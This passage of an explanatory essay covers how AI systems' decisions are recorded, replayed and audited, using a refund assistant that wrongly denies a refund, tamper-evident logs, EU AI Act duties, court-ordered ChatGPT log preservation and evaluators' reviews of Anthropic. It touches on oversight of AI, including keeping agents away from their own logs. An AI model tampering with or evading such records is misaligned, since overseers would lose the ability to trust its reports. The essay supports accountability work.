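| Each tool call with its arguments, response and time | What did the outside systems report? |
| Filter decisions | Did a filter block or replace anything? |
| Final message and changes made in other systems | What did the customer receive, and what happened to the order? |
| Names or roles of staff who approved or overrode a step | Could a person have stopped it? |

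Many companies save the customer's message and the final reply because these appear in the chat window. An officer investigating a refusal could read it in a log of only these messages, but couldn't tell whether the model, an old policy or a filter caused it.

A complete record doesn't have to be large. The hidden instructions are the same in thousands of requests, so the shop can store each version once and put only its hash in each run record. If each run then takes 50 kilobytes and the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, six months of records take up about 90 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. The customers' personal data in those records is a greater concern than their size.

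### Replaying an episode

In a replay, the officer runs the assistant again but gives it the recorded responses instead of connecting it to live systems. Suppose that the record of the disputed refusal contains these three rounds:

| Round | Assistant's action | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order A173 | In transit, 16 days late |
| 2 | Search for the refund policy | Version 6: refunds for parcels more than 21 days late |
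| 3 | Deny the request | Filter passed the message, customer received it |

Nobody had updated the search index after the shop replaced version 6 with version 7, which allows refunds after 14 days. The customer was therefore entitled to a refund.

In a replay, the assistant looks up the order and receives "in transit, 16 days late". It then searches for the policy, receives version 6 and denies the request. This confirms that the recorded inputs can lead to the refusal.

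The officer can then test whether the old policy text caused the denial by replacing version 6 with version 7 in round 2 and changing nothing else. Because the assistant samples its words, one run with each version isn't enough. If it denies the request in 97 of 100 runs with version 6 and in 3 of 100 with version 7, the old policy text is very probably the cause.

In most of the runs with version 7, the assistant tries to issue a refund in round 3. The recording has no response to that action, because the original run never issued a refund. That doesn't matter here, since the officer only wanted to know what the assistant would decide, but it matters much more if a replay departs from the original earlier. If the assistant escalates the case in round 1 instead of looking up the order, the recorded response is still the database entry for the order. An assistant that received it would be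 continuing from the result of an action it never took.

The failure occurs because the response depends on both the action and the environment, *Oᵣ* = Env(*Aᵣ*; *Eᵣ*), while a recording preserves the response to just one action. Replay software should therefore compare each new tool call with the recorded one, including its arguments, and stop if they differ. Even an identical call can need a different response. For example, if the replayed assistant gives the customer a credit and then checks the account balance, the recorded balance is wrong.

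Replays of longer episodes are more likely to diverge from the record. If each round has a 95% chance of producing the same action as before, a replay of 3 rounds reproduces every action 86% of the time, but a replay of 20 rounds does so only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Officers can avoid much of this by replaying one decision at a time. If the record holds the complete input to each model call, they can load the input from round 3 and rerun only that call, without repeating rounds 1 and 2, where the assistant might act differently. To see what a different action would lead to, they need something that can respond to it. Hydari and Iqbal suggest snapshots, which are copies of a database or website at one moment, and mocks, which are programs that imitate a tool. A snapshot can answer any lookup, including ones the original assistant never made. A mock returns whatever its programmer thought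 the real tool would return, so a result that depends on it is weaker evidence.

Whichever method the officer uses, the replay must not reach live tools that can change anything. A hundred replays connected to the real payment system could send the customer a hundred refunds.

### When the provider changes or retires the model

All of these replays work only if the shop can still run the same model. A shop that rents its model may not be able to, because providers update hosted models and eventually withdraw them. *Provenance by Reproducibility*, ethical.institute's statement of principles for teams that run AI systems, recommends pinning versions, which means requesting one exact version of a model instead of a general name that points to the newest version. It also recommends pinning prompts and settings and, for a fine-tuned model, the base model, the data and the adapters (small sets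 of extra weights that fine-tuning produces).

Pinning a model version protects the shop from unannounced changes to the weights, if the provider keeps its word, but the provider's kernels or batching may still change. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services let customers set a seed but promise only best-effort repeatability, because the underlying equipment can change.

A pinned version also becomes unavailable when the provider retires it. The institute argues that a team which didn't train a model can't reproduce it, but "can and must be able to reproduce operations on their own system". This is true of the shop's own software. If the run record contains the model's raw outputs, the officer can feed them to the assistant's code in place of the missing model and rerun everything else. That would show whether the code misread an action, a filter replaced the reply or a search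 returned version 6.

It can't show what the retired model would have done with version 7, because the model never received that input, so there is no output to reuse. Running the newer model on version 7 would show only how the newer model behaves, and it may have a different tendency to refuse. The institute's claim therefore holds for faults in the shop's system, but not for questions about how the model would have behaved under other conditions.

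Before the retirement date, the shop can rerun the cases that customers are already disputing, with the changes it wants to test. It can also send a fixed set of requests to the old and new models and keep both sets of answers, so a later reviewer can measure how closely the replacement resembles the original. A shop that wants to keep the model itself can choose one with downloadable weights. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up only about 16 gigabytes, though the shop would also need to keep the serving software and perhaps the hardware.

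The shop shouldn't rely on the provider's logs. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes business customers' requests and answers from its logs after 30 days, and under its "zero data retention" agreements it never logs them. If someone complained about a refusal from five weeks earlier, the shop's own record would normally be the only one under either arrangement.

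### Protecting records from later changes

A customer has little reason to trust a log that the shop could have edited after the complaint. Restricting write access reduces the risk of such edits. The assistant's software should be able to add entries but not change them, the engineers who maintain the assistant should have no administrative control over the log, and an agent should have no tool that can reach it. Ideally, separate software between the assistant and its tools writes the entries, so that the log doesn't rely on the assistant to record its own actions.

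Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks attempts to overwrite or delete old ones until a set date. This stops ordinary users and many intruders, but someone who controls the storage system may be able to turn off the protection.

A hash chain helps reveal such a change. It gives each entry a hash that depends on both the entry and the previous hash. In this toy version, the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits:

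| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order looked up | 173 | 0 × 7 + 173 = 173 | 173 |
| Policy limit in days | 21 | 173 × 7 + 21 = 1,232 | 232 |
| Outcome (4 means denied) | 4 | 232 × 7 + 4 = 1,628 | 628 |

If someone changes the policy limit from 21 to 14 to hide the outdated document, the second hash becomes 225, and the third becomes 579 instead of 628. Anyone who wrote down 628 at the time can see that the log has changed, even without knowing which entry is false.

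The toy version is easy to cheat, because changing the outcome from 4 to 53 would bring the last hash back to 628. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and there is no publicly known practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

A forger who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every later hash, so that the new chain is consistent. The shop therefore has to put the latest hash somewhere it doesn't control. A trusted timestamping service receives the hash, adds the time and signs both. If the shop sends a hash every hour, it can't rewrite an entry from last month without contradicting hundreds of signed hashes. The service receives only the hash, so this reveals nothing about the customers.

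The shop can delete personal data and still keep an append-only log if it holds each conversation in ordinary storage and puts only the conversation's hash in the log's chain. Deleting the conversation then leaves the chain intact. The shop should add a long random value to each conversation before hashing it, and delete that value along with the conversation. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message such as "refund denied" and confirm the guess by hashing it.

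These methods protect entries only after the software writes them. If the assistant logged a false tool response, the chain preserves the false response. A timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time but doesn't show that the event it describes happened, or that it happened then. If the software never logged an event, the chain has no gap, because the next entry follows the previous one.

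To find missing events, the officer needs records that another system made independently. If the payment company's statement lists a refund that the assistant's log doesn't, something reached the payment tool without being logged. Consecutive run numbers also help if the software assigns each number before the run starts, because a crashed or deleted run then leaves a gap in the sequence. The officer may be unable to detect an event that touched no other system and received no number.

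### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by the safety rules listed in Annex I. A refund assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk, but a system the same shop used to screen job applicants normally would be.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A shop that built its own screening system on a rented model and used it under its own name could be both. Four articles concern records:

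| Article | Who must act | Requirement | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, quality management documents, decisions of notified bodies and the declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |

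Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. The ten-year period in Article 18 applies to documents about the system in general, not to logs of individual decisions.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It does not change the wording of the four articles.

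A system that is on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. For years, therefore, some people may have no right to expect such logs, even when a high-risk system makes a decision about them.

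### Would these logs be enough for a replay?

A company that records only what the EU AI Act spells out probably can't reproduce its system's outputs later. *Article 12* of the Act requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, both on the market and in operation. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. Article 12 doesn't mention the model version, sampling settings, seeds or tool responses. A regulator could argue that tracing a risk requires some of these, and the standards, which are still missing, may eventually name them.

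Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. These logs must contain the times of each use, the reference database, the input data for searches that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the results. Investigators can therefore retest the picture behind a wrong match, but they may be unable to repeat a search that failed to recognise someone, because the Act doesn't require the log to include that picture. To repeat either search, they would also need the database as it stood that day, which a log that only names the database wouldn't provide.

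*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors falls short of Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or missing oversight. In the job-screening example, a log might contain the model's score and a manager's click on "approve" without showing whether the manager had seen the application. Replaying the system can't recover this because it doesn't reproduce what the manager did.

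A company that rents its model has to keep only the logs it controls, but the exact model version and serving settings may be recorded only in the supplier's logs. The revised Article 25 in the European Union's 2026 regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to secure version numbers, notice of model retirements and perhaps access to retired models, though the article doesn't list any of these.

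Six months may also be too short. A rejected applicant might learn only a year later that other applicants suspect discrimination, by which time the company could lawfully have deleted the logs. The technical documentation would still describe how the system was supposed to work. But its ten-year retention period starts at the system's launch, so if the company used the system for twelve years, the period would end before the last decisions.

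NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), a US government report, instead recommends keeping documentation throughout development and use and for some years afterwards, without specifying how many. The law firm DLA Piper had suggested three years after a system is no longer in use, and a group of music organisations at least seven. Counting from the end of use suits after-the-fact review better, because the documentation is then always kept beyond the system's last decision.

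### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

Longer retention gives investigators more evidence but exposes more private conversations. This conflict came before a federal court in New York, where The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The publishers want the original logs because OpenAI has since added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, so asking today's ChatGPT the same questions wouldn't show what it told users before the filter. The same reason for keeping original logs applies to any product that changes.

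In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside output logs that it would otherwise delete. Days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. The order suspended this practice for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for most business customers who built products on OpenAI's models. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention.

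OpenAI appealed against the order, calling the publishers' request a "sweeping and unnecessary demand" that conflicted with its privacy promises to users. But there was a good statistical reason to want the deleted chats. The judge wanted to know whether they contained disproportionate evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Suppose that copied articles appear in 1% of the chats that users keep and 3% of those they delete, and that users delete a quarter of all chats. The rate across all chats is 1.5%, but a sample of the surviving chats would show 1%, however large it was.

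The broad duty lasted about four and a half months. On 9 October 2025, the court approved an agreement under which OpenAI no longer had to keep chats marked for deletion from 26 September onward. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*).

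The parties then disputed how many logs the publishers could examine. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later resisted handing over the whole sample, but Wang ordered it to, and District Judge Stein upheld the order. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein found users' privacy adequately protected by the limited number of logs, the removal of personal details and an existing order restricting use of the material. In March 2026, Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

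In a motion of 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them unsearchable, and that it continued deleting after the preservation order. They also say that it removed so much from the 20 million logs that they became "unusable". In May 2025, OpenAI had told the court that it had no system for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say that OpenAI's own witness contradicted this in testimony in April 2026.

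OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying. If the judge agreed, missing records could hurt OpenAI more than their contents would have. In early November, the two sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the main copyright questions without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

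The case gives smaller companies a reason to plan for selective preservation. If a system can only keep everything or delete on schedule, a court must choose between compromising all users' privacy and losing evidence. A company that can suspend deletion for one customer, date range or version of its assistant can preserve the relevant runs as soon as someone complains and let the rest expire.

The shop can also keep different parts of the run record for different periods. Model versions, settings, policy documents and hashes contain little or no personal data, so the shop can keep them for years. Conversations and order details are more sensitive, and the shop could delete them once the time for complaints has passed. If customers have a year to dispute a refund but the shop deletes conversations after 30 days, the officer would have no record of what the assistant did in many disputed cases,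 even with a precise description of the assistant still on file.

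## Does a review require reproducibility?

A company may have a good record of a disputed run but no way to repeat it, because the supplier has withdrawn the model or the old GPUs are gone. Whether a reviewer can still do the job depends on whether a review needs reproducibility at all. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. A review has to test claims about what a system did.
2. A test needs evidence that doesn't rest on the word of the party under review.
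3. Repeating what the system did supplies such evidence.
4. Therefore, a review requires reproducibility.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a reviewer might be able to get independent evidence without repetition. The argument works only if repetition is the only source of such evidence, which is much harder to defend.

### What a review has to find out

Rerunning the software can't answer some of the questions in a review, because they aren't about what the system did. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) recommends that auditors check whether a system performs as its owner claims, but also whether the company adequately considered the views of workers and consumers.

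A reviewer can also find fault with a company's reasoning without running anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report from Anthropic this way and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). One reason was that the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence.

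Still, most reviews depend partly on facts about the system's behaviour. The complaints officer can't judge whether the refusal was fair without knowing which refund policy the assistant applied. So the first step of the argument holds for a disputed run, but establishing what happened is only part of the review.

Rerunning a system does little for the rest of a review. Reruns could show that a hiring model marks down everyone over fifty, but identical scores on every run are not evidence that the model is fair. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings.

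### Whose word the reviewer has to take

In 2024, NTIA considered companies' internal evaluations more mature than independent ones. But a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. The engineering association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". Forcing companies to publish their internal evaluations may not help, because staff who expect outsiders to read their findings may look less hard for problems.

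Every review requires trusting someone. A court trusts witnesses, and an auditor who checks a signed statement from a chip trusts the chip's manufacturer. But a reviewer can avoid relying entirely on the party with the most to lose by checking that party's log against records that others hold.

Repetition doesn't guarantee this independence. If the shop supplies the model, the prompt and the log, reruns the model on its own servers and reports a match, an outsider still has to trust the shop. The outsider has to control some part of the test, for example by running a separately obtained copy of the weights.

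### Human decisions and air crashes

People have long reviewed decisions that nobody can repeat. If a bank officer refuses a loan in March and the applicant complains, a reviewer in June can read the file, ask for the reasons, compare similar applications and overturn the refusal. A second decision by the officer would be poor evidence of how the first was made, because the officer now knows about the complaint.

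This is a strong objection to the claim that a review requires repetition, but the comparison with people has limits. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that methods for overseeing human decision-makers often fail with computers, and ask how anyone would judge the intent of a piece of software. A reviewer can question the bank officer about their reasons. If the reviewer asks a language model why it refused a refund last month, the model generates new text from a new prompt and may have no information about the original calculation.

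The reviewer therefore lacks a kind of evidence that is available when reviewing a person's decision, but can partly make up for it through repetition. Unlike with a bank officer, the reviewer can change one fact in the input and run the assistant a hundred times.

Air crash investigators work from flight recorders, wreckage and maintenance files, without reproducing the crash. Commercial aviation's safety record suggests that careful records are valuable. Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one accident per two million flights and credit a long joint effort by manufacturers, airlines and regulators.

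But crash investigators do repeat parts of what happened, for example by testing a surviving component or flying the recorded conditions in a simulator. They can also interpret a recording because engines and wings behave in well-understood ways. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model responds to a refund policy. A record may show that the assistant read an outdated policy and then denied the request, but it took repeated runs with both versions of the policy to show that the old text was very probably the cause. A good record can be enough to establish what happened, but establishing why often requires further runs, which need not repeat the original exactly.

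### Announcing the rules in advance

A lottery can be fair even though nobody can repeat the draw. In a lottery with numbered balls, observers inspect the balls and the machine beforehand and then watch the draw. They would learn very little about it from a second draw, which would give different numbers.

When a computer makes the draw, observers can't watch it happen. Kroll and colleagues argue that making the organisation disclose its program instead is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Few people can read source code, and in machine learning the code doesn't contain the decision rule, which comes from the data. Someone picked for a tax audit may also suspect that an official, not the published rule, singled them out. Disclosure can also do harm by helping tax cheats avoid an audit or by exposing other people's private data.

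Kroll and colleagues propose that organisations instead prove "procedural regularity", meaning that the organisation announced a set of rules and applied them consistently. The organisation publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rules before using them, so it can't secretly change them later. It also makes its random choices in a way that others can verify. Kroll and colleagues apply these methods to the US diversity visa lottery, which selects visa applicants at random.

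Suppose an agency needs a verifiable random seed between 0 and 999 for its lottery program. It secretly picks 417 and publishes a commitment to that number. Someone then rolls three ten-sided dice in public and gets 862. The agency reveals its number, adds the two numbers to get 1,279 and keeps the last three digits, so the seed is 279. The agency couldn't have picked 417 to favour anyone, because it didn't know how the dice would fall. Someone who rigged the dice couldn't have aimed for a particular seed without knowing 417. The agency must reveal its number whatever the result, or it could abandon draws it dislikes.

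The shop could use the same method for its assistant. Without it, a dishonest shop could run a request with one seed after another until the assistant refused, then log the last run as if it were the only one. At a denial rate of 1.9%, this would take about 53 runs on average. Anyone who replayed the logged run would get a perfect match. If the shop had committed to one seed per request and one version of the model, the prompt and the policy, it could offer only one run for each request.

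These methods weaken the case for disclosure more than the case for reproducibility. Fixing the rules and seed makes the draw easier to repeat than one with numbered balls. But the reviewer doesn't have to repeat it, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that the result follows from the committed rules.

These methods have two limits. The organisation has to build them in from the start; Kroll and colleagues consider tools added to a finished system far less powerful. Procedural regularity also doesn't make a rule good. If the shop had committed itself to the outdated refund policy and applied it to everyone, every check would pass and the customer would still lose money.

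### What it costs to measure a rate

Someone who examines only their own case can't tell whether a system treats a whole group of people worse. To find that out, a reviewer needs many cases or many runs.

If a behaviour has probability *p* of appearing in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with spot checks of training steps. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* for rare behaviour. The costs below assume 10 cents for a short chat and $10 for a long task by an agent.

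| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost for chats | Cost for agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 runs | 29 | $3 | $290 |
| Once in 100 | 299 | $30 | $3,000 |
| Once in 1,000 | 2,995 | $300 | $30,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 29,956 | $3,000 | $300,000 |

By the same formula, a reviewer who sees no denials in 300 runs can be fairly confident that the denial rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

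Measuring a rate takes more runs than seeing the behaviour once. The reviewer needs about 3,000 runs to estimate a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point. The reviewer needs about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling one that denies 2% of requests from one that denies 1%.

The runs also have to be independent. If the reviewer fixes the seed and uses batch-invariant kernels, all 300 runs are identical and count as one, so a reviewer who wants to estimate a rate has to vary the seed.

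When a behaviour is very rare, searching stored records can take less work than rerunning the system. An operator that handles 10,000 requests a day and keeps six months of records has about 1.8 million of them. Behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 requests should appear in those records about 180 times, though the reviewer needs a reliable way to find it.

### What one exact replay can show

An exact replay needs only one run, however rare the behaviour was. If every logit matches, the reviewer has strong evidence that the recorded model, input and seed produced the recorded answer.

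A matching replay doesn't show how often the assistant refuses. With the original seed it will refuse again, whether it would refuse in 1 of 100 runs with other seeds or in 99. For the same reason, replaying a single harmful run doesn't justify a company in calling the result rare or a critic in calling it typical.

The logits give the probability of each token that the decoder picked, so they contain some information about chance. In the toy refund case, where one token stands for the whole action, that probability is the denial rate, 1.9%. A real refusal could be worded in thousands of ways, each very unlikely, and the reviewer would have to add up all their probabilities. Running the request many times is usually simpler.

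### Internal and external audits

Raji and colleagues (2020) introduced an end-to-end framework for companies to audit their own AI systems during development. Its name, SMACTR, comes from its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents that go into the final audit report. The framework is meant to address a weakness of outside audits, which usually begin after a product has affected people. Outside auditors can often only send requests to a model and read its outputs. Internal auditors can also see the training data and earlier versions, and can recommend that the company abandon the product.

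Internal auditors use repetition mainly to find faults. Repetition improves their work but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the company still decides which tests to repeat and which results to report.

Repetition adds more to an external audit, because it lets outsiders test the company's own results, such as the shop's figure for how often its assistant denies a request. An auditor who can only send requests can reproduce results only statistically, and can't be sure that the provider hasn't changed the model in the meantime. Raji and colleagues intend the documents from an internal audit to help outside auditors as well.

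Some external reviews examine a process that nobody could repeat. Makers of medical devices in the United States must keep a design history file with evidence from every stage of development. An inspector reads the file rather than asking the company to design the device again. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). Their reviewers interview people who build, manage and use a system, and rate how it was developed as well as how it performs. The team tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. A second interviewer would get differently worded answers, but might well reach the same conclusion using the same questions and rating scale.

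### Rerunning Terminal-Bench

A rerun by Transluce, a research organisation that develops tools for examining AI systems, shows what outsiders can gain from repeating a published test. Terminal-Bench measures how well models carry out complex tasks on a computer's command line. On its official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex surprisingly scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex (36.9% versus 43.4%), though both used the same surrounding software.

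Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports that the team reran the benchmark and found a gap of 11.4 points. Whether this counts as a successful reproduction depends on how closely the results must match. The ranking was the same, but the rerun would fail a requirement that the gap match within two points.

The scores alone couldn't explain the gap, so the team examined the transcripts:

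1. It paired each failed run with a successful run by the other model on the same task, and had a language model describe why the first one failed.
2. It looked for patterns across more than 100 of these pairs. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting files. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during long jobs, such as installing large packages or cracking passwords.
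3. It checked this pattern by counting timeouts. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%.

The benchmark's instructions don't mention a time limit, so the models had no reason to choose quicker methods. On the tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 7 points higher.

Transluce concludes that timeouts probably explain the lower score, and the evidence supports this. The evidence is weaker that GPT-5.1 Codex would score higher with unlimited time, because leaving out the tasks with timeouts may also remove tasks the newer model would have failed anyway. Running both models again with a longer time limit would test this directly. Timeouts can also depend on how fast the model's provider responds that day, which may be one reason the two gaps differed.

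In this case the rerun was useful mostly because it gave Transluce transcripts. A reviewer with transcripts from the official runs could have found the timeouts without repeating the runs. Transluce also lets readers copy its transcripts and redo the analysis, so they don't have to trust its account or pay for new runs. That matters because the article promotes Docent, Transluce's own tool for this kind of analysis.

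### Can readers repeat the review?

Readers could not reproduce METR's review of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. It examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

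*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did all this without running the unreleased models. Its access to records was still valuable. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That claim was less certain in the private version of the report, and METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

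The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

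Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis, which found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other assumptions. They have much less evidence for judging the cause. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons are redacted. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted report.

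Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so its general approach is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report.

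Before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026), writing from within METR, argued against relying on an evaluator's judgment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that readers should be able to form their own view from the evidence. Otherwise they can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies will find it easier to hire the friendly one. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible, and mentions that METR didn't publish its prompts or code when it investigated an incident at OpenAI.

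METR disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. METR was right to tell readers, but they can't test whether either fact influenced the conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither, so heavy redaction isn't inevitable. But that review was a lighter exercise based only on a company report. The more confidential the evidence an evaluator sees, the less of it readers can probably expect to see.

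A second evaluator with the same access could repeat METR's analysis without making the secrets public. The two might disagree, since people can judge the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If two evaluators independently reached the same estimate, readers would depend less on the judgment of either.

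### How much sameness each question needs

The four-step argument supports only a narrower conclusion, that a review needs evidence someone other than the reviewed party can check. Whether that evidence has to come from a rerun depends on the question the review is meant to answer.

| Review question | Sameness needed | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant receive and do? | None, if the run record is complete | Records held by the customer or other companies |
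| Did the declared model produce this answer? | Bitwise, or a match within an agreed tolerance | A proof of inference, or a hardware statement signed at the time |
| Did the announced rules decide this case? | The same result from the committed rules and seed | A zero-knowledge proof |
| Did the outdated policy cause the refusal? | Statistical, with many runs for each version of the policy | A comparison of similar past cases, which is weaker |
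| How often does the assistant refuse such requests? | Statistical, with the seed varied | A search of stored records |
| Is a new model worse than the old one? | Statistical, on the same tasks and with the same time limits | Transcripts of earlier runs by both models |
| Did the weights come only from the declared data? | Bitwise, for every training step | Spot checks, which can miss a small change |
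| Was the refusal right? | An independent reviewer reaches the same conclusion | A decision by someone both sides accept |
| Can others rely on the review itself? | Readers reach the same conclusion from the published evidence | A second evaluator with confidential access |

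## Reviews that begin with a complaint from a customer or an affected person

Most people who complain about an AI system claim that the service got worse, that a decision about them was wrong, or that the system harmed them. Each claim requires different evidence, and the company usually holds most of it.

| Complaint | What the complainant usually holds | What the company holds | What the review must establish |
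|---|---|---|---|
| "The service got worse" | A few poor answers and their dates | Logs from many users, test results and a history of software changes | Whether quality fell, for whom, and which change caused it |
| "This decision about me was wrong" | The decision and their own details, perhaps someone else's better result | The data it used, the model or rule, and everyone else's decisions | Whether the company used the right data and correctly applied a lawful rule |
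| "This system harmed me" | Evidence of the loss or injury | Nearly everything about how the system worked | What the system did, whether that caused the harm, and whether the company is legally responsible |

One fault can lead to all of these complaints. If the shop's refund assistant starts using an outdated policy, regular customers may complain that it has become less helpful, one customer may dispute a refusal, and another may sue over lost money. The reviews would still differ, because the first complaint concerns the service as a whole and the others concern single events.

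### Three faults behind worse answers from Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month, when the reports became more frequent, and found three faults in the systems that run the models:

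- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
- A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. This caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters in some answers to English prompts. The error began on 25 August, and Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
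- A software update in late August exposed a bug that could remove the most probable token from the candidates. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic gave no share of requests for the last two faults. The first affected 0.8% of requests, but about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, because such users send many messages. A user who sends 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of misrouting, has a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). In practice the errors clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

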